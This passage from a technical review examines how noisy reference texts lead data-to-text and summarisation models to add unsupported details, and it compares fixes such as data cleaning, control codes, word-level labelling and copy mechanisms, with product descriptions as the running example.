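A second version of PARENT may make this worse for products. It estimates w from how often words occur together in training pairs, which helps it recognise paraphrases. If many references for jeans mention a zip, "zip" gets a positive weight even when neither the table nor the reference contains it.

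To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human comparisons between pairs of texts. Across four types of generator, PARENT's correlation with the human ranking was 0.91, compared with 0.55 for BLEU and 0.52 for ROUGE. Across 13 settings of a single generator, the correlation was 0.76 for PARENT and −0.59 for ROUGE, so a developer who tuned the settings by ROUGE would tend to choose the worse ones. But on individual pairs of texts, PARENT matched the human choice only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. PARENT is therefore useful for ranking generators but not for deciding whether a particular description contains an invented fact.

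### The Prada backpack

Guessable details matter in Chan and colleagues' Prada example. They marked the zip in their own model's description as faithful and the flap in a rival system's as wrong, although the keywords mention neither. The full Chinese keyword list includes nylon but no colour or pattern. The copywriter's reference adds a zip, a solid colour and a conspicuous letter print, but omits the nylon. The description from Chan and colleagues' model repeats the zip and solid colour and also omits the nylon.

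In training, a pair like this raises the probability of "zip" and "solid colour" for any bag with similar keywords, and it does not teach the model to mention nylon. The rival system probably learned to mention a flap in the same way, from references for other bags, so both outputs were guesses and one matched by chance.

Scoring against a reference counts a guess as correct if it matches, so the score doesn't show that it was a guess. Word overlap gives credit for the zip but not for nylon, which the source states. PARENT would give credit for the nylon, but it would still count the zip as correct and the flap as wrong. Human raters who use the reference as their standard would do the same, so part of any improvement they report could come from better guessing.

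Treating the reference as evidence is defensible for measuring factuality, since the copywriter had probably seen the bag. But it does not measure faithfulness to the source, and a shop that generates text for a new product has no reference to confirm the model's guess. Newer methods check the text against the source alone, which makes both the zip and the flap errors. The LLM judge in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* works this way. When *XQDT* has a model revise a flawed text, the prompt also allows only facts from the source.

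### Divergence as a cause of model errors

The audits show that divergence is common, but not that it causes the models' errors. Some evidence suggests that models also add unsupported details for other reasons.

Annotators judged 93.6% of ToTTo's revised references faithful to their source tables, but only 76.2% and 73.6% of the sentences from two transformers trained on those references. In one case, the table showed that Western Province lost a 1939 rugby final 17–6, but the model's sentence said they won. The two transformers differed only in their pretraining, one on books and the other on books and Wikipedia. On tables unlike those in the training set, the model pretrained on both was less faithful, at 66.6% against 74.2%, possibly because it relied more on information from pretraining.

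Imitation of the references also cannot fully explain one type of error on XSum. Models trained on it misused material from the article in 17–20% of their summaries, more than twice the rate in the journalists' reference summaries. Faulty sources may contribute too. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) aims to reduce errors on ToTTo by correcting badly structured input tables while leaving the references unchanged.

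A model's output can also diverge less from the source than its references do. Dhingra and colleagues told crowdworkers to penalize a text for any information missing from the table, even if it was true. The workers preferred the output of the best generator, trained on WikiBio, to the human references. A decoder that searches for the most probable text tends to drop details that are hard to predict, such as the name of a band. But the workers also judged how natural and informative the texts were, so their preference doesn't measure faithfulness alone.

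Larger models may be more sensitive to divergence. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, fine-tuned 12 language models on five datasets and found that the smaller ones were more resilient when references diverged from the source. This fits the imitation argument if larger models learn the additions more thoroughly. However, the comparison relies on automatic scores, and divergent pairs may be harder for other reasons. To isolate the effect of divergence, researchers have to retrain the model after changing only the references or labeling their additions.

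## Experiments that clean or label the training data

The crowdsourced restaurant descriptions often add or omit attributes. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) trained the same networks on the original descriptions and on corrected versions.

### Correcting the sources

Dušek and colleagues corrected the sources and kept the texts unchanged. A script with handwritten patterns searched each text for eight attributes, such as food, price range and area, and rebuilt the source from what it found. One original source listed a coffee shop called Cotto as by the riverside, with prices under £20. The text described it as in the city centre and didn't mention prices, so the corrected source has "city centre" and no price range.

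If a shop did the same with its jeans, every zip mentioned in a copywriter's text would also appear in the source, and the network would no longer learn to mention zips that the source doesn't list. But this works only for attributes that the patterns cover, so the claim that a straight cut hides the fat in the legs would stay in the training data unsupported.

The study measured the slot error rate, which is the number of added, omitted and wrong attribute values divided by the number of attributes in the source. These are the results for a plain encoder-decoder with attention:

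| Training data | Added | Omitted | Wrong value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06% | 15.77% | 0.11% | 15.94% |
| Only additions corrected | 0.01% | 13.08% | 0.00% | 13.09% |
| Only omissions corrected | 0.14% | 2.26% | 0.22% | 2.61% |
| Fully corrected | 0.20% | 0.56% | 0.21% | 0.97% |

Full correction removed 94% of the errors, almost all of them omissions. The network invented so little to begin with that the experiment is a poor test of invention. Cleaner data may also not be the only reason for the improvement, because correction raised the number of distinct sources from 4,862 to 8,362, which gave the network more varied examples. Dušek and colleagues left separating the two effects to future work.

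Clean data also cut the error rate from 4.27% to 0.12% in a version of the system that generates several candidate texts and picks the one that best matches the source. The SC-LSTM, a different network, improved only from 31.5% to 29.4%, so clean data alone does not fix a design that handles its source badly.

Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*, replaced the handwritten patterns with a second network that learns to read attributes out of the same restaurant texts. It works as follows:

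1. The reading network trains on the original, noisy pairs.
2. For every text, it predicts a value for each attribute, or "none" if the text doesn't mention it.
3. The procedure keeps the 40% of texts with the most confident predictions and drops any single value with below-average confidence.
4. The reading network trains again on what is left, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. The final version produces a new source for every text.

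In one training pair, the text described a pub as family-friendly although the source data listed it as not family-friendly. Such pairs teach a generator to contradict its source, and the cleaning procedure corrected this one. But it also changed the pub's price range in the source from "20–25" to "moderate" to match the text's "average prices". A generator trained on pairs altered this way has fewer examples from which to learn which prices count as moderate.

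The share of training pairs with an omission or a conflict fell from 35.5% to 16.3%, and the share of generated texts with such errors fell from 69% to 2%. Human judges, who also counted additions, found that omissions fell from 50.7% to 3.4% of outputs, additions from 4.0% to 2.7%, and contradictions from 0.7% to zero.

Neither method cleaned the data perfectly. Dušek and colleagues manually checked 200 pairs and found that their script had made a mistake in 19.5% of them. The generators still made few errors, probably because a decoder that favours the most probable words can avoid reproducing a mistake that only a minority of references contain. However, Nie and colleagues warn that their method assumes a moderate level of noise.

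### Rewriting the references

A better test of invention needs reference texts that add many details missing from their sources. Wizard of Wikipedia is a collection of conversations in which one crowdworker asks about a topic and another replies using a sentence from Wikipedia. The people replying often added things about themselves. For example, one who was given a definition of surfing wrote that they absolutely loved to surf.

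For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) paid workers to rewrite such replies so that they stated only what the Wikipedia sentence supports. The workers edited 84.7% of the replies, and the share of faithful ones rose from 20.9% to 94.4%. The researchers then trained T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder transformer, on each version. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of the model's replies after training on the original conversations and 23.2% after training on the rewritten ones, although the rewritten set was about a third as large.

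This is the most direct evidence here that unsupported statements in references cause unsupported statements in the output. However, the workers who rewrote the references also had to write as a bot, admit when they couldn't answer and avoid copying from Wikipedia, so some of the improvement may come from these rules. For example, training a model to call itself a bot may by itself make it less likely to claim that it surfs.

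Training on the rewritten Wikipedia conversations also reduced hallucination on other data. When tested on conversations about films, T5 hallucinated in 48.4% of its replies after this training, compared with 68.4% after training on the film conversations themselves, whose references contain many additions.

Clean references did not solve the problem. The 23.2% rate is still about four times the 5.6% of unfaithful replies left in the rewritten data. The remaining errors presumably come from the other causes that theory suggests, such as exposure bias and a strong language-model prior, but the study doesn't separate them. An automatic classifier trained on the rewritten replies flagged only 4.3% of T5's output, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the problem nearly solved.

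### Labelling whole examples with control codes

Rewriting more than 21,000 replies by hand is expensive. A cheaper option is to leave every pair as it is and tell the network how noisy each one is. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, did this on WikiBio, where 62% of references contain something extra, using control codes, which are labels added to the input:

1. **Score.** Each training pair gets a noise score between 0 and 1.
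2. **Group.** The scores are split into five groups of equal size, each with its own code. The cleanest fifth gets the code "hal_0".
3. **Train.** The code goes in front of the source, and training proceeds as usual. The network learns what kind of text goes with each code.
4. **Generate.** Every new source gets the code "hal_0", so the network writes in the manner of the cleanest references.

Suppose that 30% of the reference texts for jeans mention a zip that is not in the source data, but only 2% of those with the code "hal_0" do. Given this code, a model that imitates its training data perfectly mentions an unsupported zip in 2% of sampled texts instead of 30%. It has still learned grammar and vocabulary from the four fifths of the data with other codes.

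Filippova tried two noise scores. The simpler one is the share of the reference's distinct words that are missing from the source:

noise = 1 − (distinct reference words also in the source) / (distinct reference words)

For the source "jeans, blue, ZARA" and the reference "blue jeans with zip", the score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. Both "with" and "zip" count as noise, as would any paraphrase.

The other score compares two networks of the same design. One learns to predict each word of a reference from the earlier words alone, and the other also receives the source. A word counts as noise if the network with the source predicted a different word and gave the actual word a lower probability than the network without the source did. The score is the share of such words in the reference. For example, a table might list someone's profession as "writer" but give no nationality, while the reference begins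 "is a French writer". After "is a", the network with the source predicts "writer" with high probability, so it gives "French" a lower probability than the other network does.

Human raters judged the output for 200 tables:

| Training | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 51% | 67% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Code from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 | 93% |
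| Code from comparing networks | 66% | 80% | 4.5 | 96% |

Both codes made the text much more faithful. The word-overlap code produced the most sentences that were fully faithful but covered slightly less of the table. Its sentences were also shorter, averaging 17.8 tokens against 18.7 for the other code, so they had less room for both facts and errors. The code from comparing networks improved faithfulness without reducing coverage.

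However, comparing networks is likely to miss the additions that matter most for products. If "zip" is the most likely word after "jeans with a", the network with the source will predict it, and the score won't count it as noise. The method detects surprising additions, such as an unlisted nationality, much better than guessable ones. Word overlap does count the zip as noise, but in advertising copy it would also count most of the persuasive language. Generating with the code "hal_0" might then produce little more than a list of keywords.

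### Control codes compared with filtering

*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) used control codes on the original Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Each reply got three codes instead of one noise score. They indicated whether the reply used the first person singular, whether its word overlap with the Wikipedia sentence was high, medium or low, and whether an entailment model judged that the sentence supported it. To generate replies, the researchers always set the codes to no first person, high overlap and full support.

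On a five-point scale, human ratings of T5's faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64, while relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66. In one exchange, a speaker with a poor sense of balance said that even riding a bike was hard. A smaller model with the codes replied that people also use unicycles in activities similar to mountain biking, which was faithful to the source but barely addressed the speaker's remark. When T5 instead generated up to ten replies, stopping at the first that passed the same three checks, its relevance returned to 4.82, but its faithfulness was 4.42.

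Developers can also discard the noisy pairs, but this worked badly for Filippova. A network trained on only the cleanest fifth of WikiBio was barely more precise than one trained on everything (76.3 against 75.9 on PARENT's precision score), and its recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. Rashkin and colleagues had better results when they trained T5 on only the 12,000 or so replies that passed all three checks. The entailment model classified 91.9% of its output as supported, compared with 89.0% when they used control codes instead and 45.1% when they used neither method.

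The difference is likely due to pretraining, which had already taught T5 to write fluent English, whereas Filippova's network had to learn it from WikiBio. The amount of data does not explain the difference, since a fifth of WikiBio's training set is more than 100,000 pairs. Filtering should be a reasonable choice for today's language models, since they are all pretrained too. The evidence for T5 is limited, though, because human raters didn't assess the version trained on filtered data, and the entailment model that scored it had also helped select that data.

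Dziri and colleagues compared control codes directly with data cleaned by rewriting the replies. Control codes on the original conversations reduced T5's hallucination rate from 55.8% to 44.2%, while the clean data reduced it to 23.2%. The codes also made the replies less helpful, lowering their cooperativeness rating from 2.97 to 1.97 out of 4. Loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto's method of ignoring the training examples with the highest loss, reduced the hallucination rate to 42.5% with almost no change in cooperativeness. Adding control codes to the clean data lowered the rate only slightly further, to 20.8%.

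### Labelling single words

A single code for a whole reference is crude. If a reference is only partly unsupported, like the one for the cyclist Kian Emadi, a code that marks it as noisy also discourages the network from learning the correct part. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore label each word as supported or unsupported:

1. Each noun, adjective and number gets a score of 1 if it occurs in the table.
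2. If it doesn't, its score depends on c, the number of times it occurs together with a given table entry across the dataset. The score is ((c − m)/(M − m))², where M is the highest such count for any word with that entry and m is a cut-off of 5. Counts below the cut-off score 0, and the best-matching entry decides the score.
3. A parser splits the sentence into statements, and every word in a statement receives the average score of its nouns, adjectives and numbers.
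4. Words that score 0.4 or less count as unsupported.

The second step recognises paraphrases, but it can also count common inventions as supported. Suppose M is 1,000 for the entry "jeans". If "zip" occurs with that entry 300 times, it scores 0.09 and counts as unsupported, but if it occurs 700 times, it scores 0.49 and counts as supported, even if the source doesn't mention a fastening.

The method's labels matched human labels for 87.5% of the words in 300 sentences. Of the words it marked as unsupported, 80.6% were unsupported, but it found only 59.8% of the unsupported words. The network therefore still learns from about 40% of the unsupported words as if the source supported them.

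The labels control a decoder with three parallel branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. Each branch is a recurrent network with its own hidden state, and the decoder chooses the next word from a weighted sum of the three:

state = w₁ × content + w₂ × hallucination + w₃ × fluency

During training, the content, hallucination and fluency branches have weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 for a supported word, and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for an unsupported one. The content branch therefore learns mainly from supported words, while the fluency branch learns from complete sentences. For generation, the researchers set the weights to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Setting the hallucination branch's weight to 0 made the text slightly more precise but less complete, and raising it to 0.2 lowered the PARENT precision score from 79.0 to 73.0.

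Rebuffel and colleagues also tried deleting the unsupported words from the references and training a standard network on the rest. On WikiBio, human raters found 86.1% of this network's sentences fully factual, compared with 76.6% for the three-branch decoder. But it covered fewer table cells per sentence (4.07 compared with 4.46), and fewer of its sentences were at least mostly fluent (93.5% compared with 99.6%). For a man whose table lists him as a professor, historian and encyclopedist, its output described him only as a professor. A shop that cares most about avoiding false claims might accept these losses. The raters did not assess a standard network trained on the full references, so the gain from either method on WikiBio is uncertain.

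The researchers included that comparison in a harder test, training on ToTTo's original sentences, before annotators had removed the unsupported phrases. Fully factual outputs rose from 20.6% for the standard network to 32.4% with Filippova's word-overlap code, 50.0% with deletion and 55.9% with three branches. Deletion seriously damaged fluency, with only 29.4% of its outputs at least mostly fluent, compared with 91.2% for the three-branch decoder. All these percentages are multiples of 1/34, so the sample may have been as small as 34 texts, in which case the difference between 50.0% and 55.9% is only two texts.

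Some of the same researchers had earlier left the data unlabelled and changed the training objective instead. In *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020) trained the network to make a sampled sentence more likely if it scored higher on PARENT than the sentence the network would normally write. Raters judged 72.6% of the outputs on WikiBio fully factual, compared with 58.3% for an earlier system of a different design. PARENT accepts an unsupported detail if it also occurs in the reference, so this reward does not discourage the network from guessing a zip that the input omits but the reference mentions.

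### Fine-tuning large language models

Developers can replace all the human-written references with text from a large language model. Training a small model on a larger model's text is called distillation, and researchers have also applied it to phone descriptions. The new references may contain errors of their own, so a person or a program still has to check them.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, used four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to summarise news articles and chat conversations. GPT-4o then marked every passage inconsistent with the source, with at least one marked in 43% of the 111,897 summaries. The baseline models trained only on summaries with no marked passages, which amounts to filtering. Other versions also trained on the marked passages as examples of what not to write.

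One way to do this is unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p) for each marked word, where p is the probability the model gives it. If a model gives an unsupported "zip" a probability of 0.4, the penalty is 0.51. At a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 0.01. Gradient ascent instead reverses the usual loss for the marked words. That loss can keep falling without limit as p approaches zero, so training keeps pushing p down. In the experiments, gradient ascent helped only when the marked words had a very small weight, and larger weights could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text.

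In one conversation, Robert agrees to collect balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. The baseline model wrote in its summary that Robert would provide the address, while the model with unlikelihood training correctly wrote that he had asked for it. On conversations like this one, the largest model's average faithfulness score rose from 4.58 out of 5 with filtering alone to 4.75 with unlikelihood training. GPT-4o produced both these scores and the training labels, so the model may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o rates highly. A separate automatic score also rose, from 0.900 to 0.918, but the study had no human ratings, and Huang and colleagues say that the reliability of GPT-4o's labels is still an open question.

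*TrueBrief* (2026) avoids the need to label errors by creating them deliberately. A language model introduces contradictions by altering facts in a good summary, then adds small unsupported claims while paraphrasing parts of it. A small summariser is trained with these damaged versions as examples to reject. Huang and colleagues object that artificial errors often don't resemble the ones models make. For product text, this is probably a minor problem for contradictions, since changing "blue" to "black" produces the kind of error a shop wants to prevent. Plausible additions are harder to imitate, because the damaged examples would have to include the features that the model tends to guess.

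## Experiments with copy mechanisms

Even when trained on clean data, an ordinary decoder can output any word in its vocabulary. A copy mechanism changes the network so that it can output a word by pointing to where it occurs in the source. If the source describes a dress as silk, the network can copy "silk" instead of selecting it from a vocabulary of thousands of words that also includes "cotton".

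### Pointer networks

Copying from the input was tried on geometry before language. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) wanted a network to solve problems whose answer is a selection from the input, such as finding which points in a set form its outer boundary. An ordinary decoder has a fixed list of possible outputs, so a network built for 10 points cannot handle 50. When they added attention to such a network, they saw that it was already concentrated on the right points.

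A pointer network uses its attention weights over the input words, which add up to 1, directly as the output probabilities, without a context vector or a fixed list of output words. If "silk" in the input has a weight of 0.6, the network outputs "silk" with a probability of 0.6.

With 50 points, the pointer network found the exact boundary in 72.6% of cases, compared with 38.9% for a recurrent network with ordinary attention and 1.9% for one without attention. After training on 5 to 50 points, it could also process 500, but it found the exact boundary only 1.3% of the time.

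When applied to text, a pure pointer network can output only words that appear in its source. Given the keywords "jeans", "blue" and "ZARA", it could not write "UNIQLO", but it also could not write "these" or "with".

### The pointer-generator

See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, combined pointing with the usual choice from a vocabulary. At each step, their pointer-generator computes a weight p_gen between 0 and 1 from the context vector, the decoder's state and the previous word. The probability of a word w is then:

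P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (total attention on w in the source)

The first term is zero for a word outside the vocabulary, and the second is zero for a word that isn't in the source. The network can therefore copy an unfamiliar brand name, but it can still generate a wrong one.

Suppose the source lists silk as the material of a dress. The vocabulary part gives "cotton" a probability of 0.5 and "silk" 0.2, and the pointer gives "silk" 0.6:

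| p_gen | "cotton" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44 |

The pointer is right in both rows, but in the first row the network gives it too little weight and writes "cotton". With these numbers, the network writes "silk" only if p_gen is below two thirds.

The network learns p_gen from the references by maximum likelihood, as before. If a reference mentions a zip that is not in the source, the copying term for "zip" is zero, so training can make the reference more probable only by raising P_vocab("zip") or p_gen. Training on such a reference therefore makes the network more likely to mention zips and less likely to copy at that point in a sentence. For this reason, a copy mechanism is likely to work best when the references already repeat much of their source.

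See and colleagues trained their network on CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles with summaries of three or four sentences. The copy mechanism added only 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million and raised the ROUGE-1 score from 31.3 to 36.4. The plain network tended to replace rare words with common ones. For example, when an article said that Nigeria's new president was confident of thwarting criminals, the network wrote that he was confident of destabilising the country's economy. In its summary of a tennis report, it named the wrong opponent and reversed the score of the first set. The final version of the pointer-generator got the opponent and the score right.

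See and colleagues found no fabrications in the pointer-generator's output, but the Nigerian example contains an error they don't mention. In the article, the president plans to fight corruption and to curb violence in the northeast. One pointer-generator summary has him fighting corruption in the northeast. The network took all the content words from the article but joined parts of two separate plans.

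In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), annotators found factual errors in 26% of pointer-generator summaries on CNN/Daily Mail and in 74% of those from a plain encoder-decoder. This is strong evidence for copying, at least on data that suits it. The pointer-generator copied heavily on CNN/Daily Mail. Its average p_gen was 0.53 at the end of training but 0.17 when it wrote new summaries, and 35% of its sentences were whole sentences from the article, compared with 1.3% of sentences in the reference summaries.

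### Product titles made only of copied words

Some product text is short enough to consist entirely of copied words. Sellers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao write long titles to appear in search results, but a phone screen shows only about ten Chinese characters of each title. In *Multi-Source Pointer Network for Product Title Summarization*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) built a network that shortens the titles by copying alone, because they considered a wrong brand name unacceptable.

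Their network has two encoders. One reads the seller's title, and the other reads the brand and product type from the shop's database. At each step, a learned weight λ mixes the two pointers:

P(w) = λ × (attention on w in the title) + (1 − λ) × (attention on w in the database entry)

The weight is usually low at the start of a short title (where the brand belongs), high in the middle, and low again for the product type. With the weight fixed at 0.5, the network often repeated the brand, as in "NintendoNintendo".

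They trained it on about 329,000 titles that professional editors had shortened, using words from the originals. They then measured how often the brand in the short title was wrong or missing, on 40,988 test titles from the same collection and on 140,166 titles sampled from the live site:

| Method | Same collection | Live site |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder with attention | 9.82% | 28.55% |
| Pointer-generator | 2.85% | 15.03% |
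| Pointer network | 2.54% | 13.82% |
| Pointer network, database entry added to the title | 1.33% | 6.48% |
| Multi-Source Pointer Network | 0.13% | 2.89% |
| Cutting off the title | 2.42% | 6.31% |

Truncating a title cannot invent a brand, so the errors it produces must be brands that were lost or cut short. The error rates therefore include omissions as well as inventions. Replacing the pointer-generator with the pure pointer network removes the vocabulary entirely but lowers the error rate on the live site by only about one percentage point, so most of the pointer-generator's remaining mistakes evidently had another cause. Adding the database entry lowered the error rate much more, because the entry identifies the brand.

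Many of the remaining errors came from unfamiliar words. The network represented them all with the same vector, so its pointer could not distinguish one unknown name from another. Giving each unknown word its own vector reduced the error rate on the live site from 2.89% to 0.56%.

A model that only copies words from a product's title can still misdescribe the product. The title of one battery case by MOD-X includes "Nintendo Switch", "console", "battery case" and "MOD-X". The pure pointer network shortened it to "Nintendo Switch console", which would lead a shopper to expect a games console. The Multi-Source Pointer Network correctly wrote "MOD-X Nintendo Switch battery case".

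In a hand check of 300 titles, the Multi-Source Pointer Network kept both the brand and the product type correct in 97.3% of cases, against 92.0% for the pure pointer network. Sun and colleagues also tested it for a week on Taobao's app, where shoppers clicked its titles more often than titles cut off after two lines. Clicks measure how attractive a title is and don't show whether it is accurate.

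The method suits titles because a title is little more than a string of names. A 63-word description also needs verbs, connecting words and persuasive language, few of which appear in a keyword list.

### Attribute words that the network may only copy

A compromise is to let the network write ordinary words freely but force it to copy attribute words. Yuan and colleagues, at the Chinese retailer JD, did this for summaries of home appliances and bags. They wanted to prevent errors such as writing "cotton" for a silk dress. They made two changes to a pointer-generator.

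The first mechanism lets the network copy from both the attribute table and the seller's text. The network scores each word in the table by multiplying its attention on the word by its attention on the attribute's name. If "material" gets 0.7 and "silk" gets 0.6, the score for copying "silk" is 0.42. One learned weight mixes copying from the table with copying from the text, and a second mixes copying with generation, as p_gen does.

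The second change, the copy-only rule, replaces the vocabulary probability of every word on a list of attribute words with 0.000000001. In the dress example with p_gen at 0.8, "cotton" now has practically no chance, while "silk" keeps the 0.12 it gets from copying. The network could still choose another word over "silk", because the remaining vocabulary words share a probability of 0.3 and one of them could get as much as 0.24. The description might then call the dress soft and never mention the material.

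Three expert raters judged 100 summaries from each version as faithful or not, and scored their readability from 1 to 5:

| Version | Faithful | Readability | ROUGE-1, appliances | ROUGE-1, bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 64.33% | 4.39 | 32.38 | 33.33 |
| With attribute table | 72.00% | 4.43 | 32.35 | 33.30 |
| With copy-only rule | 80.33% | 4.37 | 32.52 | 33.12 |
| With both | 83.33% | 4.40 | 32.67 | 33.01 |

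The share of unfaithful summaries fell by more than half, while ROUGE-1 rose by about 0.3 points for appliances and fell by about the same amount for bags. The summaries remained just as readable.

The sample is small, with only 100 texts and 300 judgements. The percentages correspond to 193, 216, 241 and 250 judgements, so adding the table to the rule raised the count by only nine. The true rate for the full system could plausibly be between 75% and 89%. Yuan and colleagues report a significant result (p < 0.01) but don't say which comparison it applies to. The rule's gain of 16 points over the plain pointer-generator is convincing, but the three points added by the table could be chance.

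The study also does not show how much ordinary copying contributes. An encoder-decoder without a copy mechanism had ROUGE scores about as high as the pointer-generator's, but the raters did not judge its summaries.

### How errors survive the rule

Even with both changes, one judgement in six was "unfaithful". Yuan and colleagues don't break these errors down, but the design could produce them in several ways.

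The most important limitation is that the word list is incomplete. It includes only the reference words that were almost never missing from the source, and the network can generate all other words freely. If copywriters often mention a zip that the source doesn't list, "zip" will not be on the list. The rule therefore doesn't restrict the features that references most often add. It should be much better at preventing contradictions such as "cotton" for "silk" than at preventing guessable additions.

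Some false claims, such as "will not slip when worn for a long time" in the jeans example, contain only ordinary words and no attribute words.

The network can also copy a real attribute into the wrong role. If the source describes a silk dress with a cotton lining, the rule does not prevent "a cotton dress with a silk lining". The battery case that became a console and the corruption in northeastern Nigeria are both errors of this type. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) attributes the factual errors of pointer-generators to attention that moves to the wrong part of the article between words, and tries to reduce them by giving the network grammatical information about the source. A long product page gives the network many chances to make such errors, because the page may also mention accessories, other colours and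 compatible devices.

### Copying on XSum

News summaries from XSum provide a much harder test, because about three quarters of the journalists' reference summaries include information that is missing from the article. Maynez and colleagues compared a pointer-generator with three networks that have no copy mechanism, using the annotations of 500 articles described earlier. These are the shares of summaries with each type of error:

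| Network | Misused article content | Added content | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Pretrained transformer | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

The pointer-generator added content least often but misused article content most often. Maynez and colleagues conclude that it copies well but cannot draw the inferences that a summary needs. It produced the summary with the invented name "Nigel Goldsmith", which also misused the article's mention of UKIP by making him the party's leader. In the article, he only hopes to appeal to its supporters.

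Most of these differences are small. In the first two columns, the only statistically significant difference between two networks is that the pointer-generator did better than the convolutional network on added content. The networks also differ in much more than copying, so the table cannot isolate the effect of copying. With a copy mechanism alone, three quarters of the summaries still contained an error.

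The contrast with CNN/Daily Mail fits how the network learns p_gen, the probability of generating a word instead of copying it. The network learns to copy when the reference summaries repeat the article, and to generate when they contain a lot of outside information. The FRANK annotators found the same pattern, with factual errors in more than 80% of the XSum summaries from every model they checked. A shop's data is more like XSum if its copywriters add many details to a short keyword list.

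### Copying more and rephrasing less

A system that copies whole sentences rarely contradicts its source, but it also does little of the writing it was built to do. Improved faithfulness may therefore mean only that the system rephrases less.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured this by controlling how much a model could copy. They used BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder transformer without a copy mechanism. While it wrote, they multiplied the probability of a text by a penalty for each run of n copied words:

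penalty = 2^(−n²/h²)

With h set to 4, copying a run of four words halves the probability, and copying a run of eight divides it by 16. Two separate runs of four divide it by only four, so the penalty falls mainly on long quotations. Inverting the penalty rewards copying.

Rephrasing is scored from 0%, where all the text is taken from the article, to 100%. Crowdworkers judged the faithfulness of one sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting. On CNN/Daily Mail, BART normally rephrased 17.6%, and 91.2% of the judged sentences were faithful. When a penalty on copying raised rephrasing to 70.8%, faithfulness fell to 76.7%. On XSum, BART normally rephrased 80.8% and faithfulness was 45.3%, which a strong reward for copying raised to only 53.7%.

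Copying explains only part of the difference between the two datasets. At an equal 50% rephrasing, the estimated faithful share was still 84.4% for the model trained on CNN/Daily Mail and 56.7% for the one trained on XSum. Another comparison also suggests that training data matters. Dreyer and colleagues trained BART twice on the same set of multi-article summaries, with the source cut to 800 words in one run and 500 in the other. At 50% rephrasing, the faithful shares were 68.9% and 64.4%, respectively. They explain that with the shorter source, more of each reference summary draws on text the model never saw, so it learns to invent more.

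In a comparison of five systems on CNN/Daily Mail, a pointer-generator had the highest faithfulness, at 92.5%, but its rephrasing rate was only 5.5%. BART was almost as faithful and rephrased three times as much. The pointer-generator's advantage over older networks may therefore matter much less with pretrained models.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, applied the same reasoning to methods meant to improve faithfulness. They divided a set of news headlines into four groups according to how many of each headline's words came from the article, and trained a separate BART model on each group. No step in the training aimed at faithfulness. Crowdworkers then judged the output for 200 articles:

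| Model | Words taken from the article | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on all data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |

Loss truncation's gain of almost four points over the model trained on all the data is no greater than copying alone would bring. Linear interpolation between the third and fourth groups gives about 87.8% for a model that copies as much as the one with loss truncation.

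Systems can do better than this trade-off. Ladhak and colleagues trained a checker to choose among the outputs of the four group models, taking the one with the fewest copied words among those it classified as faithful. The chosen outputs took 64.6% of their words from the article and were faithful in 84.2% of cases. Interpolating between the second and third groups gives about 81.7% at that level of copying. When the choice was based on human judgements instead, 98% of the headlines were faithful at a similar level of copying, so the group models often produced a faithful rephrasing, and the difficulty was recognising it.

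A shop wants product text to copy words like "silk" exactly but rephrase the supplier's sentences. The copy-only rule makes roughly this distinction because it applies to single words. However, Yuan and colleagues did not measure rephrasing, so part of their gain could come from copying longer passages.

### Training language models to copy

Today's decoder-only language models learn to copy through their ordinary attention layers, without a separate pointer. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of models' reasoning before an answer repeats the prompt. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, between 20.0% and 43.7% of three-word sequences were copies, and the share rose in all seven models as the prompts grew longer.

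*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that models copy less accurately as the text gets longer or more repetitive, and suggests that this is because they combine two procedures. One keeps track of the position in the source, and the other searches the source for the last few words written and copies whatever follows them. The second procedure fails if the same words occur in several places. Product specifications often repeat words. If a table lists three sizes and each has a line beginning "Width:", a model that searches for "Width:" could copy the number for the wrong size.

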